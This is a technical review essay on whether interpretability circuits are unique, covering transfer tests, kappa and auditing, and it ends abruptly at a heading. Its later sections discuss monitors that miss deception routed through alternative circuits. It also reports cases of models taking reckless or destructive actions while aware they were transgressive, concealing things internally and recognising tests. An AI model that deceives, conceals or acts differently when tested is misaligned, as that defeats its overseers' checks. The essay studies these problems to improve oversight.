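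*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these effects in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. After ten heads were removed, the score gap was 0.97 higher than it would have been if nothing else had changed. Of this, 0.51 came from increased contributions by the remaining components, excluding those that normally suppress copying. The rest came from weaker suppression and normalisation. So only about half of the recovery came from anything like a backup, and a small drop in performance after damage does not prove that the model contains a complete second circuit.

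Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are not backups, because they support the task when the model runs normally. Makou and colleagues likewise distinguish interchangeable circuits from compensation after an intervention. But a circuit found by DiscoGP has to work with about 97% of the model's edges set to zero, which is itself a severe intervention. Some of its components may be active only under those conditions, and others, like the negative name mover, may reverse their usual effect. To tell whether two circuits operate in parallel, researchers would have to measure what each contributes while the whole model is running.

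## Do different circuits describe different mechanisms?

Two circuits that share few edges could describe the same computation, if each search kept a different selection of interchangeable edges. They could also describe different computations. If so, an explanation based on one circuit leaves out another way the model reaches its answer.

Suppose a language model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It could identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it could go straight from Dallas to Austin. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats these routes as complementary pathways within one computation and distinguishes them from separate circuits that are each sufficient for the task.

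### Three tests

A transfer test runs each circuit on the inputs used to find the other. For example, a circuit that had only memorised which capital goes with which city would fail on an obscure town, while one that first identified the town's state might succeed. Failure to transfer is evidence that the mechanisms differ. Success is weaker evidence that they are the same, because two different methods can both work on every input, as long multiplication and repeated addition do.

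An interchange test copies an internal value from one prompt into another. If a researcher replaces the model's internal value for "Texas" with its value for "California", the route through the state should lead to Sacramento, but the direct route should still lead to Austin. The test can distinguish two methods that always give the same answer, if the researcher knows which intermediate value to swap.

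The third test compares the circuits' answers prompt by prompt, because two circuits with the same average accuracy, such as 90%, can make their mistakes on different prompts.

### Copying rare and common words

Makou and colleagues used all three tests in their study of copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target. There are five prompt conditions: four draw words from a single frequency band each, and the fifth mixes all four bands. For each of five Pythia models, the researchers ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts from each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

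The task and the ablation were the same throughout, and each model had one fixed threshold. The table shows how much the circuits overlapped and how well they worked on words from other conditions.

| Parameters | Jaccard overlap, same band | Jaccard overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
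| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, so word frequency affected which edges ACDC kept. But most of the disagreement also occurred between samples from the same band. Across the models, 16–46% of edges appeared in only one of the three samples. Circuits still worked almost equally well on prompts from another sample of the same band, with accuracy between 99% and 102% of the original.

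The edges found in all five conditions were not enough for the task, retaining 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The circuits therefore share a core of edges that most of them contain, and keeping only the edges found in every circuit discards much of that core.

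Another experiment started with the edges common to all bands and added edges described as specific to one band. The added edges helped other bands 81–97% as much as their own. In all five models, however, they closed the entire gap on the original band between the common edges and the full circuit. The experiment therefore probably added every edge in the circuit outside the common set, including many that several bands share, which makes the high transfer less surprising.

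The circuits also transferred unevenly. In the largest model, circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on the rarer words, while the rarer words' own circuits scored 80% and 86%. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for more common words.

They consider the small advantage on a circuit's own band a side effect of interchange ablation, because it disappears under zero ablation. But the larger models' circuits barely work under zero ablation, so there was little advantage to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was bigger, at five to seven percentage points, but too variable to be statistically significant.

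A smaller experiment on grammar gave similar results. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a noun while ignoring a nearer noun of the opposite number. Circuits again transferred well between frequency bands. The only statistically significant advantage for circuits on their own band was 1.9 percentage points, in the 410-million-parameter model.

### Would the tests have noticed two mechanisms?

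To check this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. In six of these, switching off attention heads damaged copying but not table recall, while switching off MLP layers did the reverse, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

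ACDC's circuits for the two rules had an average overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. A circuit for one rule scored 58% on prompts for the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would score 50%. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms.

But the two rules require different answers, so a circuit for one was bound to fail on the other. A harder control would be a model with two separate ways of producing the same answer, because both circuits might then transfer perfectly. Makou and colleagues accept that their evidence does not settle whether the Pythia models contain several independent routes. It does rule out the simpler idea that each frequency band has its own mechanism that fails on other bands.

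Their interchange test has a similar limit. They copied the full model's internal state at the last position from one prompt into another, and in the four larger models the answer followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same whether or not the prompts came from the same band. But they made the swap in a late layer, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the model has probably already found the word to copy. The result therefore shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but not that it finds the answer in the same way.

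Swapping values from the middle of a computation is a more demanding test. *Circuit Condensation* applied this test to the published account of how GPT-2 performs the IOI task. Swapping the output of the name-mover heads changed the answer as predicted in 99.5% of cases, but swapping the signal that is supposed to steer those heads away from the repeated name did so in only 64.5%. Swaps at random edges produced the predicted answer about 1% of the time. The account is therefore partly right about the intermediate step but incomplete.

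### Testing edges or whole components

The result of a transfer test also depends on which edges the researcher keeps active. An edge-level test keeps only the edges in the circuit. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one in the circuit. If a circuit includes one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, the source-level test keeps the other 49 as well.

Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions. Depending on the model, accuracy was 12% to 62% at the edge level and 51% to 99% at the source level, with a difference of 22 to 85 percentage points within a single model. Source-level tests can therefore make an incomplete circuit look sufficient. They can also hide differences between circuits, because two circuits with the same source components get the same score even if they have no edges in common.

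### Thousands of ways to analyse one task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It also uses GPT-2 small and the IOI task but varies how the analyst looks for the circuit. It crosses scoring objectives, ablations, reference prompts, evaluation metrics, thresholds, prompt wordings and random samples, using only options from published software. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. A circuit passed the threshold in 7,561 of them.

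A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each statement gives the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the circuit is spread. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications. The most common statement (41% of specifications) was that the behaviour is widely distributed and mainly in early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it is concentrated in a few components in late layers.

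The median overlap between circuits was only 4%, but the circuits also differed in size. A third had ten edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000, nearly a third of the model's edges. About 18% of pairs contained one circuit of each size. The overlap in such a pair cannot exceed 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one.

Fixing the evaluation metric reduced the disagreement between statements from 73.2% to 59.4%. Comparing only circuits of the same size and leaving size out of the statement reduced it to 27.1%. When the statement included size, disagreement between same-size circuits was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen circuits of the same sizes, so the searches find circuits that are more consistent than chance.

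These averages hide large differences between sizes, as the table shows for the full statement.

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Pairs with different statements | Same figure for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of ten-edge circuits make up 53% of the same-size comparisons, and pairs of 10,000-edge circuits make up 36%. At 10,000 edges the statements never differ, which lowers the average rate of disagreement. Large random circuits look stable only because they touch every component and so always produce the same statement. At each size from 20 to 2,000 edges, 34–58% of pairs disagree.

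### What agreement in function measures

Mahale argues that the circuits also work differently, so the conflicting statements are not just different descriptions of one mechanism. The evidence is a comparison of which prompts each circuit gets right and wrong. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but this was almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance. The study measures this with Cohen's kappa:

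κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two circuits always succeed and fail on the same prompts, and 0 means they do so no more often than expected by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used this measure to compare the errors of image classifiers with those of people. Mahale's circuits had an average kappa of 0.015.

The smallest circuits were 51% accurate, about the same as guessing between the two names. They do not perform the task, so a low kappa shows only that they fail in unrelated ways, not that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for getting the answer right.

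The largest circuits were 95% accurate, but at that level kappa depends on very few prompts. Suppose two circuits each get 95 out of 100 right. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is 1 if they get the same five prompts wrong, 0.16 if they share only one error (and so agree on 92 prompts), and −0.05 if they share none.

Averaging can lower kappa further. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that kappa is zero if exactly one of the two systems is perfect, however good the other is. Such pairs may be why the largest circuits had an average kappa below 0.05, although their average accuracy of 95% and agreement of 92% would suggest about 0.16.

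Most of these mistakes come from cutting the circuit out of the model, not from GPT-2 itself. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the full model chose the wrong name in 225 of 26,000 IOI prompts, or 0.9%. A circuit that is wrong 5% of the time therefore makes at least four-fifths of its mistakes on prompts that the full model gets right. Two circuits could contain the same mechanism and still make different mistakes because cutting them out damaged them differently.

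The study of copying is another reason not to treat a low kappa as proof of different mechanisms. In the four larger models, Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, but kappa was only 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different bands and close to zero for circuits from the same band. The lower kappa within bands is odd. Those circuits come from different samples with different test prompts, so the comparison may have paired unrelated examples. Makou and colleagues still concluded that their circuits were equivalent, whereas Mahale drew the opposite conclusion from similar kappa values.

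A better comparison would check each circuit against the full model, including on the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did this for a hand-built IOI circuit and several automatically discovered ones. Under mean ablation, the circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. Errors tend to occur when the two names have similar scores, which makes them harder to reproduce, but the gap remained when the researchers compared only prompts with similar margins between the two scores.

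Restoring selected attention heads at particular word positions in the hand-built circuit raised the share of the model's errors that it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The omitted heads therefore influence the model's choice, even though the circuit hardly needs them to answer correctly. Two circuits can agree on nearly every correct answer because both omit the same part of the mechanism.

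### Why the two studies disagree

Makou and colleagues change the words in the prompt and keep the method fixed, so their circuits are answers to nearly the same question, while Mahale also changes what counts as a circuit.

Comprehensiveness, one of Mahale's four metrics, measures how much the behaviour degrades when the circuit is removed. It accounts for 52% of the 7,561 specifications because searches using it almost always produced a circuit that passed, while most candidates failed on the other three metrics. A circuit chosen for comprehensiveness resembles a blocking set, whereas one chosen for sufficiency has to produce the behaviour on its own.

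Blocking sets can differ even if there is only one mechanism, because either input of an AND gate is a blocking set by itself. If one input comes from an early head and the other from a late head, two analysts could describe the same gate, yet one could attribute the behaviour to an early layer and the other to a late layer. This may also explain why so many of the ten-edge circuits cannot do the task, since a few edges can be enough to break a behaviour but not to produce it.

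*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found that the choice of method can affect a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers more than the choice of task. Circuits found by two scoring methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits found by one of those methods for two different tasks.

Mahale's results are good evidence that a claim based on one circuit depends heavily on the analyst's choices, but not that GPT-2 uses thousands of different mechanisms for IOI. The copying results show that circuits with different edges can describe the same mechanism, at least when only word frequency changes. They do not show that a model has only one mechanism for a task.

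To settle the question, a study would have to keep the model, task, ablation, metric and error limit fixed, and compare only circuits of similar size that meet the limit. It could vary the removal order or the sample of prompts. It would then test every circuit at the edge level on the same new prompts and compare each circuit's scores with the full model's. Swapping intermediate values inside the full model would show whether the model uses the routes that the circuits describe. The study would also need a control model with two known routes to the same answer.

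Mahale's planned replication on Pythia-160M could show whether the statements are equally unstable in another model. But it varies nearly the same settings, so it would not settle whether different circuits describe different mechanisms.

### When one task contains several mechanisms

Different prompts can also require different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by writing several versions of each of four tasks, varying the wording, complexity or subject matter. For example, IOI sentences had either two people or three. They found a circuit for each version in up to three models, keeping the top 5% of edges, and ran it on the other versions.

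| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. If only one circuit transfers, it may include everything the other needs and more. Some failures to transfer could also result from the fixed size limit, which may exclude edges that matter for a different version.

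In the box task, the circuits changed gradually with the position of the object being asked about. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more edges and transferred better.

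Repeated sequences transferred in every case, which fits the copying results of Makou and colleagues. Results on IOI, the task Mahale used, were much less uniform. Part of the disagreement between those studies may therefore come from their tasks, since copying may be unusually likely to have a single mechanism.

A researcher who mixes all the versions may not notice any of this. Rai and colleagues deliberately combined addition and the box task in one dataset. The separate circuits for the two tasks failed on each other's prompts, with faithfulness scores of −0.17 and 0.12. But a single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, as good as or better than the separate circuits, and almost all its edges came from one or both of those circuits. So a high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

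They suggest grouping the prompts by which edges seem to matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the grouping mostly separated the two versions. The circuits covered clearly different versions in four of these pairs, while random groups produced a visible boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random.

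*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate IOI circuit for every prompt. The method runs the whole model normally and follows the signals that make each attention head attend to a particular word, so it avoids the damage caused by switching off most of the network. The circuits grouped by the order of the names in GPT-2 small, but depended more on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M.

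The same heads often appeared in several groups but received different signals. Shared components therefore don't prove that two circuits use the same mechanism, just as different edges don't prove that their mechanisms differ. Makou and colleagues could not have detected these differences in signals, because their circuits record which components are connected but not what information passes between them. The tracing method removes the highest-scoring signals one by one until the head's attention drops, but removing another group of signals might have had the same effect.

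One label can also cover several mechanisms in behaviour that matters for safety. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied three forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. The three forms relied on largely the same attention heads, but 26 of the 96 heads examined mattered more for one form than for the other two. Some of these 26 worked together, while others could compensate for each other. Neither of the other two forms had heads specific to it, so a circuit found on either could miss the heads specific to the first.

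## What can one circuit establish about a safety-relevant behaviour?

Finding one minimal circuit that reproduces a language model's deceptive answers establishes only that the circuit is enough to produce deception. It doesn't establish that any particular component is necessary, that the circuit is the model's mechanism for deceiving people, that removing it would stop the deception, or that the model is honest whenever the circuit is inactive.

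### Five claims about one circuit

The earlier five-component example shows how the claims differ if we take the behaviour to be deception. Component a infers what the user believes, b uses this to produce a lie, c and d together do the same by another route, and e does nothing. Deception needs a, plus either b or both c and d. Greedy removal in one order returns {a, b}, which is a correct circuit.

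| Claim | What researchers must show | Is it true in the example? | Does finding {a, b} show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} is enough | Deception continues with everything else off | Yes | Yes |
| b is needed | Deception stops when b alone is off in the full model | No, because c and d take over | No |
| {a, b} is the mechanism | The intact model uses this route and no other | No, there are two routes | No |
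| Removing the set removes deception | The set is a blocking set | Yes for {a, b}, no for {b} | No |
| When the set is quiet, there is no deception | Every lie, on any relevant input, activates the set | Yes if "quiet" means that neither is active, no if it means that they are not both active | No |

If the model still deceives when everything outside {a, b} is switched off, that one test shows that {a, b} is enough. The result applies only to the prompts, ablation and tolerance used in the test, but it remains true even if other circuits are also enough.

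To test whether the model needs b to deceive, a researcher has to switch off b alone in the full model. The circuit {a, b} fails without b, but the full model still deceives through c and d. A component can therefore be necessary to a circuit without being necessary to the model.

Removing {a, b} stops the deception, but only because both routes need a. If neither route needed a, {b} would be a correct circuit, yet removing it would not stop the deception. Engineers might want to keep a, because a model has to work out what users believe to help them. They would then have to block both routes, but the circuit {a, b} does not show that c and d exist.

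Researchers can test the effect of removing the set by switching it off in the full model. Deception may stop only because the model can no longer write coherent sentences, so they also need to check that its other abilities remain intact. Removing random sets of the same size gives a useful comparison.

To claim that {a, b} is the mechanism, researchers would also need to show that the intact model uses this route, which they could do by swapping intermediate values, and to rule out other routes. The full explanation here is "a, with either b or both c and d", and no single minimal set contains it.

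### Monitoring a circuit

A monitor that raises an alarm when a and b are both active will miss every lie that goes through c and d alone. To catch every lie, the monitor has to cover every sufficient set. It could raise the alarm when all the members of any minimal set are active, which requires a list of every minimal set, or when any member of a blocking set is active. Watching a would catch both routes, but it would also cause false alarms whenever the model works out a user's beliefs for an innocent reason.

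Ablation alone can't settle this claim. It shows what happens when researchers turn off a component on prompts they chose, but a monitor depends on when the component is inactive without intervention.

Suppose the model lies about facts through b, and lies about its own actions through c and d. If every test prompt is about facts, c and d stay inactive, removing b stops every lie, and greedy removal returns {a, b} whatever order it tries the components in. A monitor on b would pass all its tests but miss lies about the model's actions. A minimal set can therefore be unique on the test prompts and still leave out components that the model uses to lie on other prompts.

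### Refusal

Refusing harmful requests is one of the most studied safety-relevant behaviours. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced it to a single direction, a pattern across the numbers in a model's internal state. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work that complicated this account. Researchers found families of directions that influence refusal, and evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Several studies also found that interfering with these internal sites can weaken a model's safeguards.

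*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a search for directions that are independent, meaning that removing one barely changes how the model represents the others. The search found several that influenced refusal more than random directions did, and the paper concludes that refusal has multiple independent mechanisms. Each additional direction tended to have a weaker effect, perhaps because the search became harder or because the model contains only a few such directions. Independent directions could still feed into the same later computation, so the result doesn't prove that there are several complete circuits.

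*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions for 11 sets of prompts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts ranged from requests for help with crimes to questions too vague to answer. The paper reports the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, for one of the models. It was typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

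Yet strengthening any of these directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The effects differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. Some directions led to warnings about harm, while others led the model to say that it was not human or did not understand.

Joad and colleagues then broke the internal state down into simpler features. They found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and a larger number specific to one topic or style. The 11 directions therefore appear to be different mixtures of overlapping sets of features. Different directions, like circuits that share few edges, do not necessarily reflect different mechanisms.

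*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates two parts of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, one linked to dangerous content and the other to more general deflection. The model's outputs fit either two independent circuits or two detectors that feed a single circuit. One part has a detectable effect from layer 9 and the other from layer 20. This difference makes the parts easier to tell apart, but two detectors feeding one circuit could also act at different layers.

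Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, searched for refusal circuits in the model Qwen2.5-7B. Using the same ablation and measure of refusal, they found one circuit with 10,699 edges that reproduced 85.6% of the measured effect and another with 21,605 edges that reproduced 86.5%. An adequate refusal circuit can therefore have twice as many edges as another. The larger circuit might contain the smaller one, however, so this does not prove that there are two minimal sets. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu say that their method returns one high-scoring circuit and not a unique one.

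Whether a refusal circuit is enough to produce refusal can also depend on how the rest of the model is ablated. *CircuitKIT* describes a circuit in a smaller Qwen model that recovered 85% of the refusal effect when the rest of the model took its values from other prompts. When those values were set to zero instead, the circuit no longer favoured refusal. The researchers had not yet checked whether different random seeds or their other search method would select the same components.

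### Sycophancy

Studies of sycophancy seem to disagree about how concentrated it is inside a model, partly because they test different claims.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect sycophancy from the output of each attention head. Only the probes for a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, were highly accurate. This shows where the information is easy to read, but a head can carry information that the model never uses.

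*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests whether a few attention heads are enough to produce sycophancy. The researchers switched off every head and then restored the most important ones. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two of the 208 heads brought sycophancy back to its normal rate of 32%. In Phi-4, restoring one of the 1,600 heads produced a rate of 41%, compared with 1% in the intact model. That head can produce sycophancy on its own, but it does not reproduce the model's normal behaviour. In Mistral-7B, the rate stayed at zero no matter how many of the selected heads the researchers restored.

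Removal tests can give a different impression. In *Gotta Catch them all*, one form of sycophancy had its own specialised heads, but switching off all the most important ones disrupted less than 5% of their layer's causal effect. The behaviour was easy to read from a small part of the model's internal state, even though the computation behind it was widely spread.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested both sufficiency and removal on the same circuits. They instructed the model to be sycophantic, scored its sycophancy, and then kept or removed each circuit.

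| Edges in the circuit | Score of the intact model | Score with only the circuit | Score without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,776 | 82 | 27 | 20 |
| 99,979 | 81 | 75 | 20 |

For comparison, the model scored about 23 when its internal values came from an instruction not to be sycophantic. Removing the smaller circuit therefore eliminated the behaviour, but keeping only that circuit preserved almost none of it. The larger circuit passed both tests. Sycophancy would look about ten times more compact in a report that used only the removal test than in one that also required sufficiency.

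### Deception and hidden objectives

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) traces lying by switching off units one at a time (zero ablation) and identifying the most influential ones. In the five-component example, this method would find component *a* but miss *b*, *c* and *d*.

Some evidence suggests that a detector for one kind of lie can miss others. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which detectors often failed to generalise between types of lie, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. This could be because the model produces different lies through different internal routes, or because the detector learned the wrong thing. For example, "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" can activate similar neurons, so a probe may confuse lying with negation. In both cases, the absence of a detection is weak evidence of honesty.

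A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether such a goal would depend on one site inside the model or several.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of the training these models received, and the results of their alignment assessment. Finding a circuit for a hidden goal is not one of its main premises.

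Order dependence also appears to be untested for refusal, sycophancy, deception and hidden objectives, since none of these studies reports an experiment that changes only the removal order. The two refusal circuits in Qwen2.5-7B came from EAP-IG, which has no removal order. But *SafeSeek* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm, Sahara, that uses a greedy search to select attention heads important for refusal. Like other greedy searches, it could overlook heads that matter only in combination.

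Chen and colleagues tested removal order directly in GPT-2 small, and the exhaustive searches for alternative explanations used even smaller networks. Joad and colleagues warn that models with 70 billion parameters or more may have richer or more redundant circuitry, but Méloux and colleagues found fewer alternatives when they trained a tiny network to do more tasks. Single circuits could therefore be more or less reliable in the largest models than in the ones researchers have tested.

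### Documentation under the EU AI Act

Companies may also want to use circuits as legal evidence. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Mahale quotes Annex IV, which says this documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

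None of these passages requires a circuit, and a provider could explain a system's general logic without one. Annex IV also applies only to high-risk systems, not to every model that might deceive people. But a provider that did file a circuit would need the explanation to pass an audit.

Mahale argues that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. Otherwise the filing may reflect the auditor's settings more than the system. A company could also try many reasonable settings and file whichever explanation makes its system look best.

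Mahale's loosest standard requires at least 80% of defensible analyses to support the same statement. In the IOI experiment, the most common statement for a company's technical file had 41% support. Mahale also tried a simpler statement for the people affected, with only two possible versions. The more common version had 73% support, also below the standard. These analyses mixed circuits that reproduce the behaviour with sets that only disrupt it, so auditors who first agreed on what to test might agree more often.

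Agreement between auditors is not enough, because two auditors who run the same program with the same default order will both report {a, b} and miss c and d.

Two auditors can also find different circuits without contradicting each other. If one finds {a, b} and the other finds {a, c, d}, each can run the other's circuit and confirm that it is sufficient for the behaviour. They can also agree that removing a stops the behaviour and removing b does not. Their findings would conflict only if a filing called one of the circuits the mechanism. A second auditor should therefore test the filing's claim as well as repeat the search.

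### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that predicting or controlling a model may not require a unique explanation, but they consider non-uniqueness a problem if the aim is to understand the model. They also raise the possibility that no explanation will be unique unless researchers add stricter criteria.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu changed one direction in a model's internal state, which lowered its average sycophancy score from 80 to 39. A circuit of only 2,998 edges could carry almost all of this effect. But replacing only the part of the state along that direction with its value from a non-sycophantic run removed 30% of the model's preference for sycophantic answers, while replacing the whole state at the same layer removed 81%. Researchers can therefore control much of a behaviour without identifying everything that normally produces it.

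Preventing the deception completely is harder, but it doesn't require a unique circuit either. Researchers could switch off components in the full model and find that removing component a stops the deception, without knowing about c and d. Removal and monitoring depend on covering every route to the deception, which researchers can do without deciding that one circuit is the correct explanation.

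How well a circuit predicts a behaviour also depends on which of the behaviour's mechanisms it includes. The circuit {a, b} correctly predicts deception whenever a and b are active, but it predicts honesty when the model lies through c and d. Testing the circuit on new inputs can expose this mistake, so it is a much better check than repeating the original search. The right inputs are hard to find, though, because a dangerous behaviour may be rare or appear only in situations researchers did not think to test.

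Different circuits can also support the same general account, so researchers could disagree about many edges and still agree on an important part of the mechanism. In the copying experiments, Makou and colleagues found that the components common to every word-frequency condition included an unusually high share of heads already known to help models copy. In the largest model, this common set included all 25 heads that showed the characteristic pattern of attention to the word being copied.

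Another reply is to search for an alternative circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how four models represent the difference between living and non-living things. When the researchers removed each model's circuit and searched again, they found almost nothing that could replace it. They conclude that the original circuit is not an arbitrary choice among many equivalent ones, although they acknowledge that a larger or more distributed backup could exist.

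This test would also miss an alternative circuit that shares an essential component with the first, as {a, c, d} does with {a, b}. A negative result therefore rules out some separate alternatives but not overlapping ones.

Méloux and colleagues also point out that some sciences accept several valid theories of the same phenomenon. In physics, for example, Newton's and Lagrange's formulations of mechanics give the same predictions in the cases both cover, so a physicist can use whichever is more convenient. The circuits {a, b} and {a, c, d} are not equivalent in this way. Someone who treats {a, b} as the whole mechanism would expect removing b to stop the behaviour, while someone who treats {a, c, d} as the whole mechanism would not. It makes sense to accept both circuits only as parts of one larger explanation.

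### One line of evidence among several

Evidence from a model's internals usually accompanies other evidence. Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many, and list false confidence from partial understanding as one of its risks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes a 49-page alignment assessment. About four of those pages, in a section on the assessment's reliability, cover the analysis of the model's internals. The rest includes automated tests of behaviour, monitoring of the model's use within the company, and a review of its training data.

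Internal evidence can reveal what behaviour alone does not. In the card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that they were transgressive. *Section 4a*, from an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, also describes internal signs of concealment that did not appear in the model's written reasoning.

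Researchers can show that a model is concealing something without a complete list of circuits, provided they can reliably recognise signs of concealment. To conclude from the absence of known signs that a model is concealing nothing, they would need to show that every form of concealment produces at least one of those signs.

A positive finding can still leave the effect on behaviour unclear. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports internal signs that the model recognised a test in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Signs counted only if they were linked to a concrete choice by the model. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a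 test, the test prompts may never activate a route that it uses elsewhere.

Several lines of evidence can also miss the same behaviour. Suppose behavioural tests find no deception, and a monitor on {a, b} detects none on the same prompts. The monitor seems to confirm the test result, but both methods will miss any deception that uses c and d and occurs only in situations the prompts leave out.

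## What should be run and reported instead of a single set?

A researcher who has found {a, b} can look for the route through c and d in several ways. The check that needs the least compute takes minutes on GPT-2 small, but no practical method can list every alternative in a whole language model.

### Repeating the search in random orders

The simplest remedy is to run greedy removal several times, shuffling the order each time. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) used this approach on a small transformer that predicts radar signals from recordings of a person's movements, to find which of its 18 attention heads and MLPs make its predictions follow the Doppler law. Under this law, the frequency shift of a radar echo is proportional to the target's speed towards or away from the radar.

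Their search adds the most helpful component at each step until the circuit recovers a required share of the model's agreement with the law. It then removes unnecessary components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest resulting circuit. They repeat this while raising the required share from 30% to 90%, each time starting from the previous circuit. The final circuit has nine components and recovers 91% of the agreement.

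Keeping only the smallest result discards the evidence of alternatives. The paper does not show whether the eight orders led to different circuits. One head outside the smaller circuits attends to early moments in the recording, much like a head inside them, and the researchers suggest that such heads may be redundant. Saving all eight results would have required no extra runs and might have shown that some orders kept one head and some kept the other.

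The eight orders also cover fewer possibilities than they seem to, because each round shuffles only the components it has just added, and the adding step breaks ties in a fixed order. With 18 components there are only 262,144 subsets, so testing all of them might have been feasible.

The number of orders tried matters more in a larger model. If a fraction p of all orders leads to a particular alternative subset, the probability that R random orders all miss it is (1 − p)ᴿ.

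| Orders that return the alternative | Chance that 8 orders miss it | Orders needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 4% | 8 |
| 1 in 20 | 66% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 299 |

The first row fits {a, c, d} in the five-component example, and the last fits the version where the alternative to b has 99 parts. If eight orders all return the same set, up to 31% of orders could still return a different one, at 95% confidence.

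ACDC takes over five hours per run, so 59 runs would take more than 12 days on one graphics processor, although the runs could be split across several. The search would still miss alternatives that no order returns, like those in the exclusive-or network.

### Testing each member in the full model

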